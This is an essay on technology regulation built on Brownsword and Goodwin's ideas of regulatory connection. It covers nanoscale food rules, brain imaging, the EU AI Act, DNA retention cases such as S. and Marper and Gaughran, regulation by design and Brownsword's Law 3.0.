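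Johnson and Post thought the internet needed law of its own, and people often say the same of other new technologies. In *Regulatory connection I*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) quote the internet campaigner John Perry Barlow, who thought law adapts at "a pace second only to geology in its stateliness" and would fall ever further behind. People who share this view sometimes complain of a "regulatory void", meaning that no law deals specifically with the technology. Brownsword and Goodwin think it is easy to overstate the problem. The regulatory environment may have a default signal for unclear cases, which in some settings is to do nothing without clear legal authority and in others to go ahead. General law may also apply. Existing safety rules, perhaps with some adjustment, may cover a product before it goes on sale. Afterwards, doctrines such as product liability and informed consent give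 some protection to people injured by a product or procedure.

Lord Krebs gave the Lords the example of an ice cream with the usual ingredients but with its fat in nanoscale form, so that it needs less fat. European law already covered it, because all food had to be safe, but it was unclear whether the ice cream was a "novel food", which needs approval before sale. If it was not, the manufacturer could sell it under general food law, although nanoscaling may change how an ingredient interacts with the body. Someone who fell ill could sue, but would have to show that the ice cream was the cause, which is hard if the illness takes years to appear and scientists have barely studied the subject. General legal doctrines therefore help least with slow and uncertain harms, which are the harms precaution is meant to address.

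Brain imaging is a harder test because it may unsettle the ideas on which general law depends. In their introduction, Brownsword and Goodwin mention it as a possible aid to criminal law and as a threat to privacy if people can no longer keep their innermost thoughts to themselves. Sethi quotes their remark that disruptive technologies challenge the assumption that people are "autonomous and in control of our actions". The reading list for their chapter on getting connected includes several works on neuroscience and criminal responsibility, and one by Brownsword on mental privacy.

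Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argue in *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004) that existing legal doctrine can absorb whatever neuroscience discovers. Criminal responsibility mostly depends on whether a defendant was capable of acting rationally, not on whether his will was free in any deeper sense. A scan showing that his brain caused the act is no defence by itself, because brains cause everything that people do. But Greene and Cohen expect vivid evidence of this kind to weaken people's belief in retribution, and would welcome a system that punished only to achieve some good. If they are right, the law of responsibility would still apply to the new cases, but many people would no longer think it just.

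Existing privacy law also covers many uses of brain imaging. Data protection law covers a stored scan of an identifiable person, and informed consent covers patients and research volunteers. The law is less clear about a suspect who refuses a scan. With a warrant, American police can usually take his blood, but they cannot make him testify against himself. If a scan could reliably show what he remembered, it would measure his body, like a blood test, and reveal his thoughts, like testimony. This would leave a narrow gap in the law, which a court or legislature could fill without creating a separate body of law for brain imaging.

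### Keeping regulation connected

Once regulators have connected their rules to a technology, they have to keep up with it. In *Regulatory connection II*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) say that regulation should ideally bind to a technology and evolve with it. Regulators who rely on traditional rules can start with hard law and soften it, or start with self-regulation and harden it. Either way, the flexibility regulation needs to keep up with the technology is in tension with the predictability people need to know what the rules require.

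One way to soften hard law is technology-neutral drafting, which describes a result or an activity without naming a technique. In an extreme case, a requirement that food be safe will never become outdated, but it doesn't specify what tests a manufacturer of nanoscale ice cream should run. Another way is to delegate powers to a minister, who can amend the rules faster than Parliament can. Companies must then plan for rules that may change at short notice, and Parliament has less opportunity to object.

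Courts can also interpret a statute according to its purpose. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". The technique that produced Dolly the sheep a few years later involves no fertilisation, so an anti-abortion campaigner, Bruno Quintavalle, argued that the Act did not cover embryos made that way. The High Court agreed in 2001, and Parliament rushed through a ban on reproductive cloning. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act had always covered these embryos, because Parliament had plainly intended to regulate embryos created outside the body. This interpretation kept the Act applicable to the new technique, but the law had been uncertain for more than a year.

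Self-regulation has the opposite weakness, because an industry can revise its own code quickly but its members may ignore it. Lord Selborne had chaired a group that drafted a voluntary code for nanotechnology companies, and the Lords committee wanted such codes to have effective monitoring. A government that adds monitoring or penalties to an industry's code moves towards co-regulation. Companies are then more likely to comply, but because a breach now has consequences, they will also want the code to be exact and stable, which may make it as hard to revise as a statute.

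The food inquiry faced the same tension in defining a nanoparticle. International standards set the upper limit at 100 nanometres. This gives companies a clear rule, but it would exclude a particle of 120 nanometres, and manufacturing usually produces a range of sizes. The committee wanted regulators to consider everything below 1,000 nanometres and ask whether the small size changed how a substance interacts with the body. That test follows the risk more closely but is less predictable, because a company might need new research to find out whether its product was covered.

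The committee also recommended that the Food Standards Agency formally review the suitability of legislation every three years. Brownsword and Goodwin say this shows an admirable awareness of the challenge, but they wonder whether regular review is the best that regulators can do. A fixed date makes an agency look for problems before anything has gone wrong, and it tells companies when to expect changes. But a product launched just after one review could be on sale for almost three years before the next. The UK Government accepted the need for regular reviews but did not commit to three years, saying the interval might be shorter or longer.

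Reviews can also miss things, and they don't change the law. The review the Agency published in August 2008 found no major gaps, but less than eighteen months later the committee reported that the position was unclear in practice. Most of the relevant law was European, so the Agency could not amend it. In June 2009 EU ministers had agreed on a draft that would bring engineered nanomaterials expressly within the novel food rules and included a quick way to update the definition. Negotiations collapsed in 2011 over food from cloned animals, so the resulting delay had little to do with the pace of nanotechnology. The eventual replacement applied only from 2018, and two more reviews could have reported the same problem in the meantime.

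### Artificial intelligence and disconnection

Writers on AI now use similar ideas. Leenes says a "regulatory disconnect" exists when existing regulation does not satisfactorily regulate current or emerging practice. People can disagree about what is satisfactory, and he notes that companies such as Uber tend to call for new rules that favour themselves. He cites a 2023 US Supreme Court decision as a hint that existing law may be enough to protect artists. The Court applied ordinary copyright doctrine and sided with a photographer against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The case is weak evidence about AI, because Warhol made his picture of the musician Prince without it, and the Court did not have to decide whether a company may train a model on artists' work. After finding a disconnect, regulators following Leenes's model arrive at a remedy by defining the problem, looking for gaps in existing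 law, justifying intervention and choosing an instrument.

The EU's AI Act began to disconnect from the technology before legislators had finished the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI systems in technology-neutral terms and based its rules on how people used them. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) recounts that the arrival of large general-purpose models led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules for them.

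Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, describe the remaining mismatch in different terms. They approve of the neutral definitions but object that the Act sorts changing systems into fixed risk categories. A system may be low-risk when a company releases it and become high-risk later. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They think this encourages companies to avoid the rules by staying below the threshold. The threshold has the same strength and weakness as the 100-nanometre limit. A company can check it easily, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

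They conclude that the Act will need continual amendment. The Act does let the Commission change the threshold without a new statute, an example of the delegated powers that Brownsword and Goodwin describe. It is less clear how often the Commission should use such powers. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls for modular rules, real-time monitoring and several triggers for action, while *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns against revising the law too often. Both sides recognise that the technology is moving faster than the law, but they disagree about how much predictability to give up to keep pace, and the idea of disconnection cannot settle that question.

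The idea is more useful for deciding whether to legislate at all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that current regulation assumes humans control the activities it covers, while an autonomous AI can make and carry out decisions by itself. The paper first examines how far existing rules already make users responsible for what their AI does, and then how regulation should deal with that responsibility. This is a version of Brownsword and Goodwin's test for a regulatory void. Replacing an employee with an AI changes little if a rule makes the company answerable for a result however it came about. But if the rule requires proof that a person knew or intended something, the company may escape liability, and legislators know which rule they have to change.

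## Technology as a means of regulation, from DNA profiling to AI

Technologies that develop faster than the law can also help to enforce it. *Technology as a regulatory tool* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012) begins with two stories from one day's *Times* in June 2006. One was about a network of speed cameras that would identify a speeding car by its number plate and produce a penalty notice within minutes. The other was about a 58-year-old architect whom the police had interviewed, but not charged, over a complaint of theft. They had taken a routine DNA sample, which matched samples from places where young girls had been indecently assaulted many years earlier.

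Brownsword and Goodwin say the newspaper was in effect celebrating both technologies. They quote a report for the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, which predicted that people would not always know when someone was monitoring them. For example, a driver can see the camera above the motorway but can't tell whether it has scanned his number plate.

### S. and Marper v. United Kingdom

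The chapter's main case, the European Court of Human Rights' *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), is about how long the police may keep DNA from people like the architect. Police arrested S. in January 2001, when he was 11, for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him that June. Police arrested Michael Marper in March 2001 for harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both, and refused when S. and Marper asked for these to be destroyed.

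Until a few months earlier, the law had required the police to destroy samples after an acquittal. Parliament changed it in 2001 after public disquiet about two cases in which DNA had linked one suspect to a rape and another to a murder, but prosecutors could not use the evidence because the police should already have destroyed the samples. Under the new law the police could keep both the sample, which is the cells themselves, and the profile, which is a string of numbers that a laboratory derives from the cells and that the police store on a national database.

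S. and Marper lost in three British courts. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Waller accepted that samples could reveal far more than profiles, but thought the police needed them to check for errors and to upgrade the database. Lord Justice Sedley, who dissented, thought chief constables should consider each case and destroy the material if satisfied that the person was free of any suspicion. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life at all. Baroness Hale thought it did, since little could be more private than knowledge of one's own genetic make-up, but she agreed that the police had good reason to keep it.

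In *Grand Chamber judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), decided that December, the Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private life. The judges held that storing the data interfered with private life even before anybody used it. A cell sample contains information about a person's health and relatives, and nobody could foresee what scientists might later learn from it. The British government compared a DNA profile to a barcode but admitted that the police had used profiles to look for suspects' relatives and to estimate ethnic origin. Fingerprints revealed less, but the judges thought that keeping them was also an interference.

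An interference can be justified if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and the government had impressive figures to support its case. In September 2005 the database held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law. The police had linked 8,251 of them, about 4.6%, to crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders and 116 rapes. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the larger database had helped to fight crime. But the figures did not show how many of these links had led to convictions, or how many had depended on keeping profiles indefinitely.

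In most of the government's specific examples, a new suspect's DNA matched a stain already on file from an earlier crime. The police can find such a match by searching once and then deleting the profile. The architect's case was of this kind, so it supports taking suspects' DNA but not keeping it. In four examples, stored profiles from unconvicted suspects matched evidence from rapes up to two years later. These support keeping profiles for two years, but not indefinitely.

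The judges objected most to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power. The police could keep the DNA of suspects of any age, even for offences that carry no prison sentence, with no time limit or independent review. Scotland kept the DNA only of adults charged with violent or sexual offences, normally for three years. Britain replied that it was ahead of other countries in using DNA, but the judges thought a pioneer had a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

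The judges were also concerned about stigma. The government insisted that keeping the material implied no suspicion and served only to enlarge the database. Yet the police had to destroy volunteers' samples on request, although these would have enlarged it just as well. This is probably the most damaging point against the government, because the difference is hard to explain except by the fact that S. and Marper had once been suspects. In the textbook's terms, the purpose was legitimate and the method was at least partly effective, but the means were disproportionate.

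### Club rules, universal values and the British response

Brownsword (2009), in *After Marper*, asked whether the judges were enforcing "club rules" or universal values. Much of the judgment compares Britain with other members of the Council of Europe, and the judges allowed Britain less discretion because most members agreed with each other. A court concerned with universal values would have said less about other countries and more about why privacy matters. The difference matters if the other members change their minds, because a practice that breaks the club rules today may comply with them in twenty years. Brownsword wanted clearer signs before he would say the judgment rested on universal values.

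The two readings also suggest different responses. If a government cares only about club rules, it can move just inside the limit. At the time, Denmark could keep profiles for up to ten years after an acquittal, and France for up to twenty-five. But a government that accepts universal values has to ask what privacy requires, whatever limits its neighbours have set.

In *From law to code*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) describe how Britain responded to the judgment. The Labour government regarded DNA profiling as central to its policy on crime, was in no hurry to comply, and seemed likely to do the minimum. It lost power in 2010 before any new rules took effect. The Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition promised to implement the judgment in full, and its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 also dealt with concerns about surveillance cameras.

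Under the Act, police in England and Wales must destroy every DNA sample within six months. They must delete the profile of someone arrested for a minor offence if the case ends without a conviction. If the offence was serious, they can keep the profile for three years, and a court can add two more. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* traces this approach to Scotland. Britain may have copied the system that the judges had praised because this was the safest way to satisfy the Council of Europe, so the change does not prove that Britain had accepted universal values.

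The Act still let the police keep the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely, because the 2008 judgment had only concerned people without convictions. The European Court of Human Rights considered people with convictions in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020). A court in Northern Ireland had fined Fergus Gaughran £50 for drink-driving in 2008 and banned him from driving for a year. The police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. Northern Ireland had not yet brought in the 2012 reforms, partly because legislators had copied a drafting error from the Act that would have made the police destroy a great deal of data.

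Gaughran won because the police had considered neither the seriousness of his offence nor whether they still needed the data, and because he had no real chance of a review. The judges did not think that the length of retention was always decisive, but they required a state that claims the power to keep data indefinitely to provide effective safeguards. Amankwaa and McCartney (2020), in *Drawing a line on data*, point out that the ruling conflicts with the 2012 Act itself. The Act had seemed fully compliant when it was passed, but eight years later it was open to challenge.

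The case also shows that a court's reasoning, like a statute, can become disconnected from technology. When the UK Supreme Court ruled against Gaughran in 2015, it noted that his photograph was on a local database that could not match faces. By the time the European Court of Human Rights decided the case, the police could upload the photograph to a national database with facial matching.

*Gaughran* gives some support to both of Brownsword's readings. The judges again counted countries, and found that only four of the thirty-one they surveyed kept DNA profiles indefinitely after a minor conviction. But they also rejected the government's argument that more data prevents more crime, because that argument would justify storing information on the whole population. This objection would be just as strong if every country in Europe kept profiles indefinitely.

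### Surveillance, design and moral community

A DNA database makes it more likely that the police will catch an offender, but it doesn't stop anyone from offending. Design can prevent the offence itself, for example when a car won't start until the driver buckles up. The book's last chapter is titled *From law to code*, after this shift from rules to design, and its reading list includes Brownsword's earlier article on "code, control, and choice" and work by Karen Yeung on regulation by design.

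In a 2009 lecture, Brownsword explained why the shift would worry him even if the technology enforced the right values. According to SCL's report, he argued that people would increasingly act out of self-interest instead of morality, and so would no longer do the right things for the right reason.

Suppose a customer doesn't steal from a shop because he respects the owner's property. If the owner installs cameras, the customer also has a selfish reason to be honest, and after a while even he may not know which reason he is acting on. If the owner then fits doors that lock whenever someone tries to leave with goods they haven't paid for, his honesty makes no difference to what happens. The shop has less theft, but a moral community, in Brownsword's sense, needs members who try to do right because it is right.

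The argument is weak when applied to a single shop, because an honest customer remains honest in front of a camera, but it is stronger when applied to a whole society. In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's later books, Lucy compares agency to playing the piano, which improves with practice and declines without it. People might lose a great deal of this practice if design prevented most wrongs throughout their lives, though they lose very little from one locked door.

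The obvious reply is that victims matter more than an offender's moral education. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, largely accepts this. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the state conditions Alex, a violent teenager, to be incapable of violence. The prison chaplain suggests that a man who chooses evil may be better than one who has goodness forced on him. Brownsword objects that Alex's interest in making moral choices does not clearly outweigh the interest he shares with his victims in being alive and reasonably well, since a person must be alive to live morally. He thinks the chaplain should say only that it is better to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to be conditioned to do it.

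This version is much easier to accept but less useful to regulators. It compares two people who both do right, while a regulator usually has to compare people who cannot do wrong with people who sometimes will. If the wrong is murder, the concession seems to settle the matter in favour of prevention. Few people develop their characters by deciding against serious wrongs such as flying a drone into an airliner. The moral community argument is stronger against designing out small wrongs, such as rudeness or queue-jumping, because they do little harm and practice in choosing to do right might be valuable. It is also stronger against conditioning people than against locking doors, because a locked door does not change a person's motives.

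Regulating by design also creates a problem for law, which requires rules that are public and that people can follow. Someone who knows a rule can argue with it, break it in an emergency, or challenge it in court. S. and Marper could sue because the police had refused their request under a statute that anyone could read. When design removes people's options without notice, they may not know that anyone made a decision, let alone whom to sue. This objection does not depend on the value of being free to choose wrongly, so it applies even where prevention is plainly justified.

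### Advice to professional regulators

In 2019, Brownsword adapted the textbook's framework for regulators themselves in a discussion paper for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. The paper, *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, keeps connection and effectiveness but replaces prudence and legitimacy with "acceptability". A technology must not cross a community's red lines, which resemble the textbook's boundary markers, and its benefits and risks must be reasonably balanced. Acceptability now also covers the worry about stifling innovation. Brownsword turns these tests into a principle that practice should be lawful, socially acceptable, and designed for compliance and sustainability.

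Regulators can conveniently test whether a measure is acceptable by asking clients and firms what they will tolerate, but an acceptable measure may still be illegitimate. Even if most of the public had accepted a permanent database of everyone the police had ever arrested, the Strasbourg judges would still have found it disproportionate. The requirement of lawfulness rules out such a database, but only because human rights law already exists.

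The paper also considers automated risk assessment, in which software helps a firm decide whom to serve and on what terms. Some of the people it rejects may be false positives, wrongly classed as risks. Brownsword therefore discusses whether firms are open about using such systems and whether they can explain and justify the results. These are separate questions, since a firm could explain how a program reached a result without showing that the result was fair. He recommends consultation, pilot schemes and some precaution, because nobody knew at the time how legal clients would react to losing human contact.

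He also warns that people may rely too much on AI devices designed to help them, and take less responsibility. This extends the moral community argument to technology that leaves people's options open, because someone who always accepts an AI assistant's recommendations gets as little practice in deciding as someone whose options have been removed.

### Technological management and *Law 3.0*

Professional regulators mostly treat technology as something to control. In his academic work of the same period, Brownsword gave more attention to technology as a replacement for rules. He calls this technological management, which means controlling conduct through design that makes some actions impossible. As Lucy explains, the term also covers automation that removes people from an activity. For example, a mine run by robots has no miners who could break the safety rules or be hurt when others break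 them.

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes two waves of disruption. In the first, which began with industrialisation, new technologies made people doubt whether existing rules were adequate. Courts came to accept, for instance, that a business could be guilty of selling adulterated food even if nobody had intended to. In the second, people ask whether they need rules at all. Both reactions followed the closure of Gatwick airport in December 2018, when someone reported a drone near the airfield. The government widened the no-fly zone around airports, while others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there.

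His book *Law 3.0* (2020) turns this history into three ways of thinking. Law 1.0 means applying general legal principles to particular cases, Law 2.0 means considering whether the rules serve their policy purpose, and Law 3.0 means also considering whether a technology could do the job. Brownsword keeps the textbook's regulatory environment almost intact in this work, including the contrast between normative and non-normative signals. He replaces the four challenges that structured the textbook with a ranked set of responsibilities, which Lucy takes from *Law, Technology and Society*. Regulators must first protect the "global commons", the conditions that all human life and agency depend on. They must then respect the values that make their own community distinctive, and only after that balance everyday competing interests. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2020), Brownsword proposes a "triple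 licence" to go with this ranking.

The ranking makes the moral community argument much stronger. In 2009 the loss of moral choice was one worry about surveillance and design, but now the conditions for agency come before anything a particular community happens to want. The ranking doesn't settle the case of Alex, though, because a regulator may have to sacrifice either his victims' lives or his capacity to choose, and both belong to the commons.

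Downey (2021), in *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0*, agrees with most of the book but questions how new Law 3.0 is, since engineers have long built concrete barriers between lanes to prevent head-on collisions. He admits that the criticism may be semantic. However, a barrier that everyone can see differs in substance from software that a company can alter overnight or apply to only some drivers.

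Lucy's criticism is more serious. He doubts the line between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0, because lawmakers were pursuing policy goals, and others were complaining about the incoherent results, long before the disruption Brownsword describes. In 1751, Parliament appointed four committees to sort out its accumulated statutes. Lucy thinks the important break is between traditional law and a "regulatory paradigm" that treats everything as a problem to fix by whatever works. He also thinks Brownsword neglects what traditional law achieved by applying the same rules to everyone, after feudal systems had given lords, serfs and clergy different rights. Software that gave each person individual instructions could bring back some of that inequality, even if every instruction were effective. This objection could be included in the textbook's challenge of legitimacy, but a history that runs from Law 1.0 to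 Law 3.0 makes it easy to overlook.

### Good governance

Brownsword has since moved further from the textbook. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) places the 2012 book in an earlier stage of the field, when scholars were putting law in its technological context. He now wants to put both law and technology in the context of governance. Law governs by rules, software can govern by design, and many systems combine the two. In *Law, Technology and Governance*, Brownsword (2025) assesses all of them by a single idea of good governance. He keeps the textbook's interest in means other than law and still treats connection as a problem, but he explicitly says that governments should not put efficiency and effectiveness above legitimacy. He also says the people they govern have a responsibility to respect honest efforts to govern well and to protest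 in ways that do not endanger the community.

Brownsword's main addition is a distinction between "fundamental" values and "foundational" conditions, which answers his question about *Marper*. Fundamental values bind a community because it recognises them, much like club rules, while foundational conditions bind everyone because no community could exist without them. The foundational conditions he names are respect for planetary boundaries, peaceful coexistence, and a setting in which people can direct their own lives. In 2024 the Strasbourg court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private life by doing too little about climate change. Brownsword thinks the judges should have said that this right rests on a foundational right, instead of treating the climate as a matter of privacy.

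He makes the same criticism of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires AI systems to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not separately protect the conditions on which those rights depend. Someone who fears that AI threatens human survival might therefore have to bring the claim under privacy and data protection. For more ordinary uses of AI, Brownsword expects a long negotiation over how much to automate. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by machines, and he thinks scandals over automated government decisions in the Netherlands and Australia may help keep that restriction in place.

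Until institutions exist to look after the foundational conditions, Brownsword would let anyone raise them before any court. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same article that judges typically have neither the mandate nor the resources to manage technological change. Judges could assess the DNA database by comparing countries and examining police figures. They would have much less evidence if a claimant asked them to stop an AI system because it might endanger humanity.
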